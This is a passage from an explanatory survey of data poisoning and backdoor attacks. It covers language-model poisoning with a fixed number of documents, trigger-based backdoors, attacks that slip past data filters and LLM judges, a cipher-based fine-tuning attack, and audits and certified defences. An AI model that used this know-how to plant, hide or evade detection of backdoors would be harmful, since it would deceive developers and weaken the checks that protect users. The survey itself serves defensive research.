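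The team also developed a way to screen a model's answers by checking its statements against a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. It works without anyone finding the poisoned text, and it can also catch mistakes unrelated to an attack.

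Such a screen is less useful the more often it rejects correct advice. In a hypothetical case where 2% of statements are harmful and the screen also flags 10% of the correct ones, only about one in six flagged statements would be harmful.

Poisoning sometimes shows up in benchmark scores. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, most of them with 10% poison in the fine-tuning data, and trained matching clean models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of the clean ones. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, the difference reached 10%. Scores fell in models that attackers had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and rose in models trained to write negatively when the input contained the trigger or a particular person's name.

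Without a clean model for comparison, a developer could easily miss this, and few would investigate a model for being unusually truthful.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe an attacker's power as a share, which implied that larger models are safer because they train on more data, and 0.1% of a larger dataset is more text to plant.

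They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). As is usual, they trained larger models on more clean text, with the largest receiving over 20 times more than the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, despite the difference in clean text.

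The result held in other settings. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. When they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuned models also scored about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models, so the attack was collectively inconspicuous.

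#### Detectors that expect a minimum share

If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, their share of the dataset shrinks as the dataset grows. The table shows how this affects a defender. Its last three rows are rough calculations that assume clean documents average about 1,680 tokens, the same as the poisoned ones.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
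| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in the training set | 7 million | 155 million |
| Clean documents lost to a filter with 1% false positives | 71,000 | 1.5 million |
| Separation that guarantees spectral signatures will work | 410 standard deviations | 1,900 standard deviations |

The last row applies Tran and colleagues' condition for spectral signatures, which required a separation of 11 standard deviations with 5% poison. The condition is stricter than necessary, but a detector that looks for the strongest pattern in 155 million documents is unlikely to find one that only 250 of them share. Thousands of harmless patterns, such as a website's standard footer, would be stronger. SPECTRE has a related problem because the defender has to specify what fraction of the data is poisoned. Activation clustering's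 size test was designed for classes with around 15% poison.

A filter that scores each document separately finds the same fraction of the 250 poisoned documents in a large dataset as in a small one, but it discards more clean text as the dataset grows. Developers may accept that, since they already discard a lot of low-quality web text. A fluency filter would probably find these documents easily because they contain gibberish. Souly and colleagues left such defences to future work.

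An imperfect filter can also help. If it removes 60% of the 250 documents, 100 remain, which was too few in these experiments. But an attacker who expected this filter could still succeed by planting 625 documents, which would leave 250. Even 625 documents are a tiny share of the dataset.

Training on clean data after the attack gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether poison in the pretraining data would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since found that it can survive, even when all the later training data is clean. Poisoned web text in the pretraining data can therefore still be a risk for developers who carefully control their fine-tuning data.

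### When filters fail on the data

The filters that Draganov and colleagues had tried on known attacks failed against their own attack, Phantom Transfer, which poisons fine-tuning data so that a model favours a chosen person, country or religion. The attack survived 11 data-level defences. The word filter and the judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Less informed versions of these filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so the filters did little better than chance.

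Having another language model rewrite every response in the poisoned data weakened many of the attacks, but they still worked. A classifier stopped one attack out of four, even though it was trained on examples of the same poison, which no real defender would have.

Counting 11 defences somewhat overstates the evidence. One was a control that deleted 10% of samples at random. Four others, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, look for unusual samples or groups in the data, but in the main tests all of the data was poisoned, so there was no poisoned minority to find. The judge's failure is stronger evidence, because it was told what to look for and didn't need a clean majority.

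Phantom Transfer also differs from the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied because its success depended on the proportion of poisoned samples in the dataset. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This suggests that an attacker would need to supply much of a fine-tuning set, so it is important for developers to know where their data came from. Draganov and colleagues recommend recording the data's origin and supplementing data filters with audits of the trained model and methods that examine its internals.

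Their own audits had mixed results. When they asked poisoned models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judging model flagged a problem in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

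### Auditing the trained model

Several recent audits do better, at least on the attacks they were designed for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that searches a model for traces of poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's responses with those of the original model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses an AI agent to investigate the model and its training data.

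| Audit | What the auditor needs | Poisoning detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model's weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Sun and colleagues | Outputs of the model before and after fine-tuning | 45 of 53 strong attacks, 11 of 55 weak ones | 1 of 30 models |
| Egler and colleagues | The fine-tuning data and both models | 56% of audits | 1% of audits |

The rates are not directly comparable, because each team tested different attacks.

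#### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. The auditor gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message, and the model often responds with fragments of its training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output almost completely predictable.

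The detection figures in the table come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) and are for models that produce a fixed response after the trigger. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still achieve this about one time in 18. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six further models that wrote insecure code after a trigger.

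Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes triggers easier to find. But an auditor can't count on this, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger.

The scanner is less suited to backdoors without a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, the trigger is a whole task, such as writing verse. They write that methods that try to reconstruct a trigger do not directly apply here, because there is no particular word or phrase to find.

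Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search on their backdoored models. They added about 24,000 words and word fragments to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real auditor's list might not include it. In some models, almost any added word produced the behaviour, which hid the trigger but was also a sign that something was wrong.

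#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Sun and colleagues' method for detecting poisoning doesn't need a trigger. The auditor measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-word predictions on each of 141 tasks, then collects responses from both versions of the model on the three tasks with the largest changes. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's, the auditor reports poisoning. In one example, an attacker had poisoned a model so that its verses mentioned Guatemala, and the word appeared in 87% of them.

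This worked with only 10 to 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones. The method depends on how much the poison changes the responses, so it can work when the poison is a small share of the data. It correctly named the poisoned task for 45 of the 53 models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. It found only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks, some of which could still matter, since a developer would want to know about a model that inserts an advertisement into every third answer.

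Testing only three tasks keeps false positives low. When Sun and colleagues tested all 141, they flagged 21 of 30 clean models, because running more tests produces more false alarms, as it does when checking thousands of groups for a drop in accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new patterns in a model's output. The standard method flagged one clean model, which had started to use "make sure" a lot.

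The method can also miss a strong attack. One model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses, but the original model already wrote about birds, so the word didn't count as new. The poisoned task has to be on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean. When the clean fine-tuning data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method identified the poisoned task in at most 2 of 12 models, because the other tasks had changed more.

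An auditor can also compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. The reviewing model missed seven poisoned updates and wrongly flagged 12 clean ones. Five of the seven had a poison rate of 4%, and their summaries contained only one or two lines of evidence.

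#### An agent that investigates

Egler and colleagues studied attacks on companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The attacker is a customer who wants to remove the model's safeguards. The team tested eight attacks whose data passed ordinary content moderation because each example looked harmless.

Their auditing agent, which used the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, could read the data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests for harmful behaviour. In one case, it worked out a cipher from three training examples and sent both models a harmful request in that cipher. The original model didn't understand the request, but the fine-tuned model complied. A standard safety test in plain English would not have detected this.

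The agent detected more attacks with access to both the data and the models than with either alone. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it detected 23% of the attacks from the data alone and 1.4% by only questioning the models. It detected 48% when it had both and a safety test it could adapt to the suspected attack. Additional tools for summarising data and running code raised this to 56%.

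That best result depends on allowing one false positive. The false positive rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false positive, the detection rate with all the tools falls from 56% to 6%, while the version without the additional tools still detects 45%. A company that audits thousands of honest customers would probably do better with the simpler version.

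## What staying inconspicuous costs the attacker

A poison instance that closely resembles clean data is hard to detect, but it also changes the model less. The attacker can compensate by adding more poison instances, but these take more effort to plant and give the defender more chances to notice the attack.

Suppose a model predicts a room's temperature by averaging 1,000 past readings, and the average is 20 °C. An attacker who wants it to predict 21 °C adds false readings that all have the same value.

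| Value of each false reading | False readings needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 121 °C | 10 | 1% |
| 31 °C | 100 | 9% |
| 23 °C | 500 | 33% |
| 22 °C | 1,000 | 50% |

If genuine readings often vary by two or three degrees, a poisoned reading of 23 °C looks ordinary, while one of 121 °C stands out. But the attacker needs 50 times as many poisoned readings at 23 °C as at 121 °C, and they make up a third of the data.

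### Strength against detectability

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They started from an existing attack on LASSO, a method that fits a linear model and drops the less useful features. This attack pushes each poison instance to the edge of the permitted range, as do the "optimal" attacks on spam filters and digit classifiers.

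They mixed two such instances with 40 genuine samples from each of three datasets: spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried gave the poison the highest scores every time. One of the three only measured the distance to the nearest neighbour.

Frederickson and colleagues then added a penalty to the attacker's objective:

objective = damage − φ × outlier penalty

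The number φ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. In most of the tests, the penalty was zero while the poison instance stayed within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour, and infinite beyond that. When the distance was short, the poison instances usually no longer had the highest outlier scores. As the distance grew, both the damage and the outlier scores generally rose.

One experiment measured how much hiding reduces the damage from poisoning, using an artificial dataset with two features, 50 genuine points and one poison instance. Without a detector, the poison instance lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded points more than 1, 3 or 5 units from their nearest neighbour, accuracy fell only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%. Staying within the threshold therefore reduced the damage by about three quarters.

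Frederickson and colleagues recommend a sensitive detector in this case, but their figures barely support that, because the strictest threshold did no better than the middle one. They also warn that a sensitive detector rejects genuine samples when the data drifts. A loose threshold might give a defender most of the benefit while rejecting fewer genuine samples.

### A stealth factor for regression

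Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied the trade-off for models that predict a number in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attack is indiscriminate and aims to raise the model's mean squared error. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and maximises

α × error of the poisoned model − (1 − α) × risk of detection

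The stealth factor α runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean a stealthier attack. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage.

The attacker doesn't know which detector to expect, so the risk function uses only the clean model and its typical error, σ. It multiplies a poison instance's losses under two copies of the clean model, one shifted up by σ and one shifted down. For a single poison instance at distance r from the clean model's prediction, this gives

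risk = ¼ (r − σ)² (r + σ)²

With σ = 1, the risk is 0.25 for an instance exactly on the prediction, 0 at a distance of 1, 2.25 at a distance of 2 and 16 at a distance of 3. The safest position is therefore a typical error away from the prediction, where the instance looks ordinary but can still pull on the model. (The paper describes the function as penalising points near this distance, but the formula does the opposite.)

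The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in size. Without a correction, the poisoned points changed abruptly from extreme outliers at α = 1 to ordinary-looking points at α = 0.6. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore rescaled both parts, which made the change gradual.

They tested the attack on four datasets: interest rates on loans (3,361 training samples), heart disease (1,599), Boston house prices (253) and the energy use of household appliances (9,868). Poison made up between 0% and 45% of the training data. They compared three defences:

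- **TRIM** fits a model, keeps the samples with the smallest errors and repeats the process with those samples.
- **Huber regression** keeps all the samples but gives large errors less weight than ordinary regression does.
- **SEVER** looks for samples whose gradients are unusually large along a shared direction and discards them.

They measured each defence's gain as the percentage by which it reduced the model's error. If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.25 with it, the gain is −25%, and the owner would have done better without the defence.

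Without a defence, error rose with α. Against the most aggressive attack, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data. At α = 0.1 the attack did less damage, but most defences had a negative gain. Small neural networks gave similar results on the two datasets where they were tested. On the loan data, the defences did even worse with these networks than with linear models.

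### Why the defences backfired

TRIM and SEVER rely on poison producing large errors or large gradients. Suppose there are 900 clean samples and 100 poisoned samples, each of the poisoned ones σ above the true line. If the clean errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, about 286 clean samples lie further from the line than the poison. A defender who discards the 200 samples with the largest errors removes only clean ones, and the poison's share rises from 10% to 12.5%. To remove all the poison, the defender would have to discard nearly 400 samples, about three quarters of them clean.

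The defender doesn't know the true line either, and training on the poison pulls the fitted line towards it. This makes the poison's errors smaller and the clean samples' errors larger. For the simplest possible model, which predicts the same number for every input, the clean samples have the larger average squared error once the poison's share exceeds

½ (1 − σ² / d²)

where d is the poison's distance from the clean average. That share is 44% for poison at 3σ, 28% at 1.5σ and 15% at 1.2σ. The stealthier the poison, the less of it the attacker needs before the errors point to the wrong samples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that this is why TRIM fails at high poison rates, but they left a proper test for later.

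The settings probably also contributed to the negative gains. Because the tests went up to 45% poison, the team chose strong defences that reject 40% of the samples. With 5% poison, at least 35% of the data is clean but gets rejected anyway. If the attack does little damage, losing that data could leave the model worse off than having no defence, even if every poison instance is removed. A defender who expected less poison would choose a lower rejection rate, but would still have to guess how much poison there was.

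### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't require this guess. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which attaches a standard deviation s to each prediction:

s² = noise in the data + uncertainty about the model's weights

BayesClean estimates the noise from the training data, including the poison. Poison that doesn't fit the clean pattern raises the estimate, so s grows with the amount of poison. BayesClean accepts samples within 0.5 s of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 s and 1.5 s for inspection, and rejects the rest. These thresholds widen as s grows, so the defender keeps clean samples that a fixed quota would discard.

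In an artificial example, TRIM started to miss poison when it made up about 24% of the data, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poison instances. BayesClean still filtered out the poison at 30%. On the four real datasets, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences against small amounts of aggressive poison. It beat most of them once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attack was stealthy. The paper shows the gains as curves and doesn't give an average improvement.

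Few attackers can supply a fifth of a training set; StingRay's limit on the malware detector was about 0.5%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have in mind networks of sensors, where many devices share the same vulnerability and an attacker who can break into one can break into hundreds. BayesClean suits that situation, where the attacker can easily add more poisoned samples to make up for the weaker effect of each inconspicuous one. However, the attack was planned against an undefended model, so an attacker who knew about BayesClean might do better.

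The description of BayesClean also leaves some doubts. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged samples too, so only those within 0.5 s of the model's prediction survived. If errors follow a normal distribution, 62% of an unpoisoned dataset lies outside that band. The printed rule doesn't match the description because it compares absolute values. If the model predicts −2 and s is 1, the rule would reject a sample labelled exactly −2. It's worth checking the rule before using BayesClean.

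DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, also performed well except on the Boston house prices dataset, where it had only eight trusted samples.

### More samples make a backdoor sturdier but easier to find

Using more poisoned samples can also expose the attack after training. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studies owners who have a trained image classifier and a few trusted images. Such an owner can test the model for a backdoor or repair it as a precaution.

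Their detector first repairs a copy of the model. For each class, it then searches for a pattern that makes the original model assign that class while the repaired copy still gives the correct label. The bigger the difference between the two models' outputs, the more likely it is that the original has a backdoor. The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The trigger was a tiny picture of an apple.

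| Dataset | Labels | Poison instances | Attack success rate | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | Dirty | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | Dirty | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Five mislabelled pictures among 50,000 were enough to create a fairly reliable backdoor that the detector barely picked up. The labels in the clean-label version would pass a human check of the data, but this version needed 150 times as many pictures for a slightly lower success rate and left a trace in the model that was much easier to detect.

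An attacker who uses few poisoned instances risks losing the backdoor when the model's owner does a routine repair. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR-10 experiments, an owner with 500 trusted images lost about one percentage point of accuracy when removing a backdoor planted with 10 instances, and nearly two points when removing one planted with 2,000. They allowed the owner to lose at most two points, so a backdoor that was harder to remove could have survived.

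Adding poisoned instances raised the detector's AUC only until the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked almost every time. The AUC was 0.76 with 50 instances. Once the backdoor works that reliably, an attacker could add more instances to make it more robust without making this detector any better, but a defender who examines the training data would have more of them to find.

Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that both survived model repair and was hard to detect. They tried to build one by splitting the trigger into eight pieces and putting one in each poisoned image. The attack still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect. An attacker who could change the model's weights directly did better, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and a detection AUC of at most 0.66.

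### A ceiling on the damage

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a cleverer one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any poison can do once it has passed an outlier detector. For any model θ,

loss of the trained model ≤ average loss of θ on clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any permitted sample

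Here ε is the number of poison instances divided by the number of clean samples, and a permitted sample is one the detector would accept.

The limit holds because training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1.5 on any permitted sample. With 3% poison, its total is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095, wherever the attacker puts the poison. The trained model's total can't be higher than θ's. No sample has a negative loss, so the trained model's average loss on the clean data is also at most 0.095. For a support vector machine, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so at most 9.5% of clean samples are misclassified.

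Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. The search also produces a candidate attack, which shows how close a real attacker could come to the limit.

The guarantee assumes that there are enough samples for the model's loss on new data to be close to its loss on the clean training data. It also assumes that the detector removes so few important clean samples that the model hardly changes. Finally, the loss function must be convex, which means that training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Deep neural networks don't satisfy this last condition.

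For two image datasets, the limit was tight enough to be useful. The detector had the true class centres and used the class-centre and slab scores. Even with 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% for pictures of dogs and fish. No attack the team tried caused more than 4% error. For spam and film reviews, the limit was far above the damage done by the best attack they found. This gap didn't mean the models were safe, because that attack still raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 23% with 3% poison.

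A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the image datasets. With 30%, the attacker could shift the centres enough to place poison far outside the original boundaries, and the error on the digits reached 40%. The 7% limit therefore does not hold for a defender with that much poison and no trusted data.

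Calculating the limit also requires the clean dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, rather than as a guarantee for a model in use. The limit covers only average loss, so it doesn't rule out a targeted attack.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that no learning algorithm can rule out a certain amount of damage from targeted attacks. In the worst case, the extra error is at least proportional to √(dη), where η is the share of the data the attacker can corrupt and d measures how flexible the model is. Halving this minimum for a given model would require cutting the attacker's share to a quarter of its original size. A particular dataset may be much safer than the worst case.

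### Poison that looks like a natural pattern

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" for pictures of other things if they contained a hat. Cats in hats could easily appear in a clean dataset, so a detector has no obvious basis for rejecting them.

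Some triggers work on models that were never poisoned. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the whole picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural equivalents of most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data. An auditor who finds a working trigger has therefore found a weakness, but can't conclude from that alone that someone planted it.

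Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption and fails when the assumption is false. Their own is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output on inputs with that feature when the training set gains one more sample that has it:

strength at k samples = output with k + 1 samples − output with k samples

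A successful backdoor must be a strong feature at some level of poisoning, because the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison and controls the output of one trained with enough. Some researchers argue that a natural feature stronger than the backdoor would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the poison. However, an owner who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data may still have a reason to target the poison.

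To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack, then searched for groups of samples that reinforced each other. They usually discarded the 10% of samples with the highest scores. Across the eight backdoors tested, this raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

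An older defence assumes instead that learning from poison doesn't help a model classify clean samples. It did better than the new method on six of the eight attacks and lost less accuracy on clean pictures in all of them. But on a clean-label attack with 10% poison, its accuracy on pictures with the trigger was only 71%, compared with 85% for the new method. Clean-label poison can violate the older defence's assumption, because correctly labelled pictures may also help the model classify clean samples.

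The strength test could miss a backdoor if the attacker used a lot of poison and the defender tests at only one sample size. In one experiment with 5% poison, networks trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so well that another poison instance changed nothing. The measured strength was practically zero until the team trained on 30% of the data instead.

#### How far the argument reaches

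Khaddaj and colleagues support the indistinguishability argument with examples rather than a theorem. The examples show that some backdoors can pass for natural features. However, a defender who has some genuine photographs for comparison could distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature if it uses a pixel pattern that never occurs in genuine photographs.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) is about designing a controller for a machine from recordings of its behaviour. It proves that some poisoned recordings are identical to recordings that a different machine could have produced without any attack. No test of such a recording alone can certify whether an attack took place, even if the defender knows that the attacker controls only a few sensors. The defender needs more information, such as a long enough stretch of data that they know the attacker did not touch.

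With such data, detection is possible in principle. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) considers a source of labelled data that was clean at some earlier time. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that defines a region where new samples from the same source fall with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The defender builds one region from the clean data and one from the suspect data. If the two datasets are independent and the order of the samples in each doesn't matter, a new sample should fall into both regions at least 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the time, so a lower rate is evidence of tampering.

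Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective backdoor always leaves a difference that their test can detect. The test relies on earlier clean data, which is the kind of assumption Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs, so the two results don't contradict each other. The guarantee is also weak, because the test only has to do better than guessing, and being right 51% of the time would be enough. In experiments, the test's error rates were close to those of a leading detector. The theory covers attackers who alter existing samples but not those who add new ones. A natural change in the data source could also set off the test.

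The SCR detector also depends on trusted data, though the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, how much poison there is or whether there is any. Given the indistinguishability argument, a modest amount of trusted data may help defenders more than a better outlier score.

Attackers who only supply data have no guarantee either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no poisoning attack has a formal proof that it escapes every efficient test. Researchers instead support claims of stealth with improvised measures or tests against particular defences. By contrast, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker who trains the model can make it look exactly like an honestly trained one, yet contain a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. This can work even if the owner verifies that the attacker followed the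 agreed training procedure, because the attacker can hide the backdoor in the random numbers the procedure uses.

It is also unclear how few poison instances a stealthy attacker needs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one can be enough for a backdoor, even if the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data. Using one instance removes the risk of using many, but that instance must produce the whole effect, which should make its negative impact easier to measure. The paper leaves open whether such an instance could get past an outlier detector.
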